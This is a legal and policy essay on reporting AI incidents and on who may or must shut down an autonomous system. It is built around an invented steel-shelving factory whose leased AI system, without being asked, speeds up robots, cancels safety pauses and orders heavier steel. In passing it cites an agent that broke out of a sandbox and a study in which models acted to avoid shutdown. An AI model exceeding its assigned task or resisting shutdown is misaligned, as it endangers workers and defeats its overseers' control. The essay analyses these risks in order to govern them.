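The Office of Emergency Services is right that a law can require too much reporting. Anthropic's scan of its records flagged 9.2 million transcripts but revealed no break-ins that the company didn't already know about. A duty to report everything suspicious would make the important cases hard to find. After the EU introduced a 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches in 2018, the British regulator complained that about a third of the breach reports it received by phone did not meet the threshold.

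Reporting rules should still cover near misses, but define them carefully. A rule could cover events in which an agent gained access it was not supposed to have, or interfered with monitoring, and exclude failed attempts, which are far more common. Under the federal guidance, a near miss must have created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Developers could also report less serious events in periodic batches, which Arnold and Llerena suggest to keep costs down. A few pages every quarter would be a small burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The burden might be larger for a small frontier developer, so the rule could reasonably give it a simpler form and more time.

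Deciding how much to keep confidential is harder. A report may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed, so publishing it immediately could help attackers. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The state will instead publish anonymised totals every year from 2027, and if its officials keep to their reading of the threshold, the first edition may be almost empty. But secrecy also prevents outside scrutiny, and outsiders found much of what was interesting in OpenAI's and METR's accounts after they became public. A reasonable compromise is to give other developers the technical details quickly and publish the rest once the flaw is fixed.

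The exemption probably would not stop a plaintiff from obtaining the developer's own copy of the report. Hoefer warns that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor, so companies may report promptly but say very little.

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. If the mistake was unintentional and the pilot reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes. Kara recommends a trial scheme for AI that would similarly protect companies that report early and candidly. This protection suits near misses well, since nobody has lost anything. It is much harder to defend once an agent has broken into someone's servers, unless it protects the company only from fines and leaves the victim free to sue.

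## A factory owner who threatens to shut down an autonomous system

Officials can learn from an incident report that a system is dangerous, but somebody still has to switch it off. OpenAI itself built the agents, ran them and shut them down in stages. More often, several firms and people share those jobs, and they may disagree about whether to shut a system down. The case below and its figures are invented.

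The owner of a steel shelving factory leases an autonomous system from a developer. The system runs on the developer's servers and works over the internet, scheduling the work, buying materials and setting the speed of 22 robots. After three months it begins doing things that nobody specified. It orders from new suppliers, cancels the usual pauses between batches and speeds up the robots late in each shift, and output rises by 11 per cent.

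Then the plant has two near-accidents within 20 days. A worker steps into a robot's area to clear a jam, expecting the robot to pause as usual, and its arm swings past his head. A week later, a storage rack collapses overnight under steel coils heavier than any the plant has bought before. The developer's staff can't explain why the system made either choice, and they ask for 30 days to investigate. The owner writes back that she will switch the system off unless they fix it sooner.

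### Who may stop it

The owner can probably shut the system down even if the lease requires her to keep it in control of the robots, though she may have to pay damages. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), a supermarket chain had closed a loss-making shop in Sheffield although the lease required the chain to keep it open. The House of Lords refused to order the shop to reopen and left the landlord to claim damages. American courts are also reluctant to order anyone to carry on a business.

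Alex Goryachev, who blogs about AI, points out that a company running agents on someone else's model can shut down only its own connection to that model. Cutting the connection protects this plant but not the developer's other customers, and it doesn't cancel the steel already on order. Suppliers can probably hold the owner to orders placed through the plant's account, so she has to write to the suppliers too.

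The developer may suspend the system if the lease allows it. Otherwise, the developer risks a claim for breach of contract, although a court would probably have little sympathy for the owner if the suspension prevented an injury.

Workers and safety inspectors have powers of their own, which vary by country:

| | United States | European Union | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | May refuse a task that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them, if there is no time to call an inspector | May leave when danger is serious and imminent, and may act to prevent harm if they can't reach a supervisor | May leave, or take appropriate steps to protect themselves and others |
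| Safety inspectors | Must go through a federal court to close a dangerous operation | Depends on the member state | Can order an immediate stop |

In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld the regulation that protects workers who refuse dangerous tasks. Two maintenance workers at a factory in Ohio had refused to walk on a wire screen about 20 feet above the floor, less than two weeks after a colleague fell through it and died. Their foreman sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift.

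The right to walk away from danger does not fully fit the shelving plant. A worn screen is dangerous every day, but the robots operate safely almost all the time, so a worker may find it hard to say when danger is imminent. A worker can also hit the emergency stop on one robot without affecting the system that controls it. The system might respond by moving the work to other robots and speeding them up. Someone on the floor therefore needs the authority to stop the whole system as well as individual robots.

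### Who must stop it

In the United States, the duty falls mainly on the owner, as the workers' employer. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to kill or seriously injure someone. This general duty is especially important because OSHA, which enforces the Act, does not seem to have a rule specifically about industrial robots. Since the near-accidents, the owner can no longer say that nobody had recognised the danger, and her letter would be strong evidence against her. If she threatens to switch the system off because it is dangerous, leaves it on, and a robot then crushes someone, OSHA could call the violation wilful. The maximum fine for a wilful violation was about $165,000 in 2025, ten times the maximum for an ordinary serious violation.

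The owner may not have to switch everything off, because a smaller measure could remove the hazard. A 1989 OSHA rule requires workers to cut a machine's power and lock the switch before they service it, which usually includes reaching in to clear a jam. If the plant had enforced the rule, the arm could not have moved, whatever command the system sent. The rack is a harder problem. Nobody at the plant used to check the weight of deliveries, because the employee who bought the steel knew what the racks could hold. When the leased system replaced that employee, perhaps nobody thought to give it those limits.

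In *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems*, Smart, Grimm and Hartzog (2021) accept that nobody can make a complex system fully predictable, but argue that the firms involved can still control how much they test it and how clearly they tell one another about its limits. On this view, the owner is at fault if she asked for more output without mentioning the racks or the pauses, and the developer is at fault if it never asked about them or never tested the system on a plant with either. The theory is useful here because neither kind of fault depends on explaining what the system did, but it is less help in deciding what to do the morning after the second near-accident.

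European law will address this more directly, but the relevant rule does not yet apply. Article 26 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) will require deployers of a high-risk system to suspend its use and inform the developer and the authorities if they have reason to think the system endangers health or safety. They won't have to know why the system is misbehaving, and two unexplained near-accidents seem like reason enough.

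The plant's system controls robots, but whether it is high-risk depends on the purpose its developer gives it. AI that serves as a safety component of machinery can be high-risk, but according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, a system intended solely for performance optimisation or automation has no safety function. A developer that sells speed control as a way to raise output can therefore argue that it isn't selling a safety component, even though a fast robot is more dangerous than a slow one.

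The scheduling is more likely to bring the system under the Act, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes allocating tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits. If the system gives the hardest shifts to whoever worked fastest last week, the owner may have to suspend it when it becomes dangerous, but she may not have to if it assigns shifts at random. It seems odd that a duty to stop 22 robots could depend on how the system assigns shifts.

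The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the deadline for listed uses, such as managing workers, is now December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as machinery, it is now August 2028. Until then, an owner in the EU has to rely on general workplace-safety law, which already requires employers to let workers stop work and leave when danger is serious and imminent.

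The developer does not employ the workers, but after two reports it knows that its product is behaving dangerously at one plant and could do the same at others. In a negligence case, it would have trouble explaining why it simply waited for the investigation to finish. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, developers will have to correct, disable, withdraw or recall systems that do not comply.

### Working out whether a stop is worth its cost

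The Hand formula can help with the owner's duty under negligence law. Suppose that a controlled stop, with people running the plant by hand for the 30 days of the investigation, costs $400,000. An accident costs $20 million, mostly in harm to workers. If *p* is the chance of an accident on any one day, the chance of at least one in 30 days is

1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰.

Multiplying this by $20 million gives the expected loss from leaving the system on. The calculation includes only one accident, since the plant would surely stop after the first.

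| Chance of an accident per day | Chance over 30 days | Expected loss | Is a $400,000 stop worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.5% | $298,000 | No |
| 0.067% | 2.0% | $400,000 | Break-even |
| 0.1% | 3.0% | $591,000 | Yes |

The break-even chance corresponds to about one accident every four years, which is too rare for the plant to measure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true chance was below 0.067 per cent, the plant would have to run the same system without an accident for about 4,450 days, or 12 years, but the developer will have updated it many times by then.

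The near-accidents allow a rougher estimate. There were two in 20 days, and at that rate the stop is worth its cost if more than about one near-accident in 150 would turn into a real one. People on the factory floor can at least discuss whether that is likely. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, an insurance company employee, estimated that there was one major injury for every 300 accidents that hurt nobody, which would suggest leaving the system on. But his figure covered all kinds of workplace mishaps, including minor ones, and later researchers have questioned his data. When a robot arm passes a few centimetres from someone's head, the chance that a repeat would injure them seems much higher than one in 150.

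A cheaper precaution might be better still. The owner could hold the robots at their old speeds, restore the pauses and require a person to approve each purchase. Suppose this costs $60,000 over the month and removes 80 per cent of the expected loss. At a daily chance of 0.1 per cent, it reduces the expected loss by $473,000. A full stop would cost another $340,000 to remove the remaining $118,000. The partial measure is better unless the daily chance is above about 0.3 per cent.

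The 80 per cent figure is weak because the developer's engineers don't know why the system cancelled the pauses. If they did, they could say with some confidence whether the limits would solve the problem. As it is, the system may be doing something else equally dangerous that nobody has noticed. An unexplained failure is therefore a stronger reason for a full stop than an explained one that looks just as serious. The owner might reasonably impose the limits that afternoon and stop the system altogether if a third surprise follows.

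English safety law would give her reason to stop at a lower level of risk. An employer there must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) the Court of Appeal explained that the cost of a precaution excuses an employer only if it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. At a daily chance of 0.05 per cent, the stop costs $400,000 and prevents an expected loss of $298,000. The Hand formula would not require the stop, but its cost is hardly grossly disproportionate. If an employer may refuse only when the cost is more than double the expected loss, the threshold for stopping falls to about 0.034 per cent a day.

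The formula also assumes that whoever decides will bear the whole loss, but an American owner usually won't. Injured workers normally receive fixed benefits from their employer's insurance without proving fault, and in exchange they can't sue the employer for negligence. They can still sue the developer, which may therefore have more money at stake in an accident than the owner does, while the owner pays for the stop. By that reasoning, the developer should urge her to switch the system off. But it has other reasons not to, since a stop at one plant will alarm its other customers.

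### Who must have made stopping possible

The authority to stop an autonomous system is worth little if nobody can stop it safely, and most of the work to make that possible has to happen before the plant opens. *Article 14* of the AI Act, which the European Commission publishes online, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override its output and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of the human tendency to rely too readily on a machine, which is probably strongest just after a gain such as an 11 per cent rise in output. The developer has to design the system to allow this oversight, and Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the training and authority to carry it out.

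From January 20, 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will require machinery to have controls that bring it safely to a complete stop. Once someone gives a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. Machinery that changes its own behaviour must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The 2006 directive that the regulation replaces already requires stop controls and, for most machines, an emergency stop. The July amendment to the AI Act also changed the machinery rules and may alter whether the Act or the regulation covers a particular AI system in a factory.

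The factory owner can herself count as the manufacturer. The definition of machinery includes separate machines that are arranged and controlled to work as a whole, and a firm that makes machinery for its own use can be a manufacturer. A plant that connects 22 independent robots to one controller may therefore have made a new machine. Similarly, Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that a deployer takes on a developer's duties under the AI Act if it repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use. An owner who leased purchasing software and later let it set robot speeds would have designed the dangerous part of the system herself.

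Some machines need an outside assessment before sale. According to a European Parliament summary, these include machinery with built-in machine learning that performs safety functions. That rule should apply if the plant's system decides when a robot slows down near a person. If the system only sets the robot's speed at other times, the developer can again argue that someone else is responsible for safety.

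Relying on an employee to watch the system and press the button is a poor solution, and the machinery rules discourage it. Under the ergonomics requirement, as set out by Certifico, an Italian site that reproduces technical legislation, designers should avoid monitoring that demands lengthy concentration. They should also avoid letting the machine set the work rate, which is essentially what the system did to the people beside the robots. A fixed speed limit, in a controller that the AI can't alter, doesn't depend on anyone staying attentive.

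Kuntz (2026), in *Who's Liable When Industrial AI Agents Go Wrong?*, goes further. Kuntz would not let generative AI control equipment or change safety settings at all, and would use ordinary code that engineers can verify instead. This is a notable concession from an executive at a company that sells AI to manufacturers. This rule would have prevented the first near-accident but not the second, which involved a purchase order rather than control of equipment.

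American rules put more of this responsibility on the employer. OSHA's 1989 rule requires new machines to have power switches that workers can lock in the off position. In England, employers must provide accessible stop controls that override any control that starts the machine or changes how it runs. Neither country's rules were written for a controller in another city, but a switch that cuts a robot's power works no matter what controls the robot.

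### California's full shutdown and the kill switch

California came close to imposing a general duty on developers to be able to shut down powerful models. Senate Bill 1047 would have required them to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly before they began training a covered model. A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and shutting down every copy or modified version the developer controlled. Developers would have had to describe when they would carry out a shutdown and consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies renting out large amounts of computing power would also have needed a way to shut down their customers' models.

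Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. *California's AI Contradiction*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites his objection that the bill applied stringent standards to even basic functions, whatever the setting. He had a point about settings, because a model that writes birthday poems needs a different kind of off switch from one that runs robots, and the bill's duty depended on the model's size. But a duty to be able to stop a model is less burdensome than a duty to stop it, and the bill's infrastructure clause made some allowance for context.

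The shelving plant would have gained little from the bill. It would not have applied if the developer had built its system on a small model. If the model was large enough to be covered, a full shutdown would have switched off every customer's copy on the developer's servers to slow down 22 robots. A copy on the plant's own computers might have been outside the developer's control, in which case the bill would not have required anyone to be able to stop it.

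California Governor Newsom's September 2026 executive order revived parts of what he had vetoed, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). It asked officials to advise on whether requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an independent body continually checking that it works, would be feasible and likely to be effective. The order imposed no duty on any developer. The checking is the most valuable part of the proposal, because an untested shutdown procedure may fail when it is needed.

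The November recommendations California's governor announced would require companies to have verified shutdown protocols for their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the state would use this power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on "real shutdown authority". Legislators can introduce bills starting December 7.

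*The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) describes a similar proposal in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced the day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill would require developers with at least $500 million in AI revenue and a model that cost at least $100 million in computing to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their systems, or face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

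Klonick, a law professor, thinks kill switches address the wrong problem. She argues that they treat the intrusion as the work of an overpowering machine, when the company had disabled its safeguards and built a poor sandbox. "Congress should regulate the door," she writes, meaning audits, incident reports, liability and standards for testing. Her criticism applies fairly well to the plant, where a locked power switch and a weight limit would have prevented both near-accidents. It is weaker as an argument against having a switch. OpenAI's staff needed days to find every running version of a model, a problem that an audit beforehand could have revealed.

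*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports that some models acted to avoid shutdown in tests, which is another reason to keep the stop independent of the system. Nothing in the plant suggests that its system would do the same, but with an inexpensive power switch on the wall, the owner would not have to depend on its cooperation.

### When stopping is harder

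Suppose that the plant also coats its shelves in molten zinc. Shutting down is then dangerous, because the zinc sets solid in its tank if the heaters stop, and a crane that stops at the wrong moment leaves a tonne of hot steel hanging over the floor. If stopping carries a 1 per cent chance of the $20 million accident, its expected cost rises by $200,000, and the break-even chance rises from 0.067 to about 0.10 per cent a day. At the higher rate in the table, stopping would then be just short of worthwhile.

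The better response is to design a shutdown that happens in stages. The system could lose control of purchasing first, then scheduling, then the robots, while a separate controller keeps the heaters on. The EU's machinery rules similarly require an emergency stop to halt the dangerous process without creating further risks. In a plant with a zinc bath, a developer that supplies only a single switch has probably not met that standard, and an owner who never mentioned the bath has made the developer's job impossible.

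The system becomes more expensive to stop as the plant comes to depend on it. After two years, the plant's only scheduler has retired, and nobody knows which supplier delivers on Fridays. Stopping the system would now close the plant for the month and cost $3 million. The break-even chance rises to 0.54 per cent a day, eight times what it was. If the owner relied on the formula alone, she could justify exposing her workers to eight times the danger because her plant has lost the knowledge it needs to run without the system.

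A court need not accept the factory owner's claim that she had no practical way to shut the system down. Just as a drunk driver can be held responsible for choosing to drink, she can be held responsible for letting the plant lose the ability to schedule production without the system. Keeping a second scheduler in practice might have cost $50,000 a year, and she could easily have foreseen that she might one day need to switch the system off. The court should apply the Hand formula to her decision when the scheduler resigned, weighing that cost against the expected harm from being unable to switch the system off. The developer may share the blame if it encouraged her to let the plant's scheduling skills lapse, or kept the schedules in a form that only its own software could read.

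In 2019, a ransomware attack disabled computers across the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro, and many of its plants switched to manual operation. Some retired employees reportedly came back to help run production lines the old way. The attack still cost the company tens of millions of dollars. A plant that had always relied on an autonomous system would have no retired employees who knew how to run it manually.

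In another version, the lease charges the owner $250,000 for any unplanned stop, which raises her private break-even chance to 0.11 per cent a day. But the charge only moves money from her to the developer and uses up no steel or labour, so it should not count in deciding how much danger her workers have to accept. A court would be unlikely to accept it as an excuse for an injury. She might still owe the money unless she could show that the developer had broken the lease first by supplying an unsafe system. Such a charge does harm even if she never pays it, because a night-shift supervisor who knows about it may hesitate to stop the system.

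The developer might also refuse to help, insisting that the near-accidents were the plant's fault or withholding the data needed to run the plant by hand. The owner should then cut the connection, cap the robots' speeds locally and tell her suppliers to ignore further orders from the system. If the robots won't run without the developer's software, she has little choice but to close the plant to protect her workers. California's proposed power to overrule a developer is aimed at frontier models, so it probably wouldn't help her. An OSHA inspector has power over her plant but not over a software company in another state.

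### The developer's remote switch

Suppose instead that the developer wants to switch the system off everywhere because it has seen the same pattern at four other plants, but the owner wants to keep it on for the extra output. A remote switch would let the developer protect workers when their employer won't, and it would be much faster than persuading hundreds of customers one at a time.

Customers have good reasons to fear a shutdown switch that the developer controls. In October 1990 the software supplier Logisticon, in a dispute over payment, dialled into Revlon's computers at night and disabled the programs that ran the cosmetics company's distribution centres. Revlon said that it lost about three days of shipments. In 2023 Polish security researchers reported finding code in trains made by Newag that stopped them from running after a rival firm had serviced them. Newag denies putting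 it there. Neither switch had anything to do with safety, so a factory owner may well worry that the developer will claim an emergency to put pressure on her when her lease comes up for renewal.

The largest dispute of this kind is between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), it began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its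 models was a security risk. Anthropic had said earlier in the litigation that it could not switch off or alter Claude once the military was running it.

The ruling still stood in mid-November, though Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeal decision does not set a general rule against remote control, because the judges were reviewing a national security decision about one supplier. An army also has more to lose than a shelving plant if its software stops at the wrong moment.

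Even so, the decision gives developers an incentive to give up control of the models they sell. California's panel wants them to prove that they can shut their models down, while the largest customer in the country may treat a similar ability as a threat. A developer that wants to satisfy both might offer a version that it can't alter or shut down after delivery. It would then have the least control over the systems used by its most safety-critical customers.

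Governments can also force a system out of use. Klonick reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models from public use. A plant that depended on one of those models could have lost it even if neither the owner nor the developer wanted to stop using it. Keeping the ability to run the plant by hand protects against this kind of loss as well as against a dangerous system.

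Much of the customer's fear is that the developer will quietly change the system or use the switch to win an argument. A switch that can only suspend the system is less threatening, particularly if the robots then return to fixed speeds instead of freezing. But a developer that can send updates can still change almost anything. The plant can reduce this risk by approving each update before installation, though urgent repairs will then arrive later. A limited remote stop seems worth having at this plant, but in a hospital or an army, the person on site should probably make the final decision about stopping the system, after seeing the developer's warning.

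The developer should also think before asking for the power to shut down the system, because if it knows about the danger and does nothing, an injured worker will ask why. Some developers may prefer not to have a shutdown switch for that reason, which is an argument for requiring one.

### Terms to settle before the system starts

The owner and the developer will find it easier to agree while nothing has gone wrong. Goryachev advises customers to settle responsibility for shutdown before they sign. Apart from who pays for an accident, which firms commonly divide by contract, the lease for the shelving plant could cover the following:

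1. **Who can stop it.** At least one named person on every shift can stop the system without asking the owner or the developer, and pays no penalty for a mistake made in good faith.
2. **What triggers a stop.** Since nobody can measure a daily chance of 0.067 per cent, the trigger has to be something that people can see. For example, one unexplained near-accident could return the robots to their old speeds, and a second within 60 days could stop the system.
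3. **What "off" means.** The robots go to fixed speeds, purchasing freezes, suppliers receive a notice, and anything like a zinc bath stays under separate control.
4. **What each side has told the other.** The developer lists the conditions it has tested. The owner lists the things that her staff know and the system doesn't, starting with how much the racks can hold.
5. **Practice.** The plant runs by hand for one shift every three months, using schedules and supplier lists that it keeps on its own computers. This is also the test of whether the stop works.
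6. **The developer's remote power.** It can suspend the system for safety reasons only, never over an unpaid bill, and must tell the shift supervisor before it acts unless someone is in immediate danger.
7. **Explanations.** The developer keeps the logs for at least a year and says within three days whether it can explain a near-accident. "We don't know" is an acceptable answer, and it counts as unexplained under the second term.
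8. **Restarting.** Someone from each company signs a short statement of what has changed since the stop. If the answer is that nothing has changed, the system stays off.
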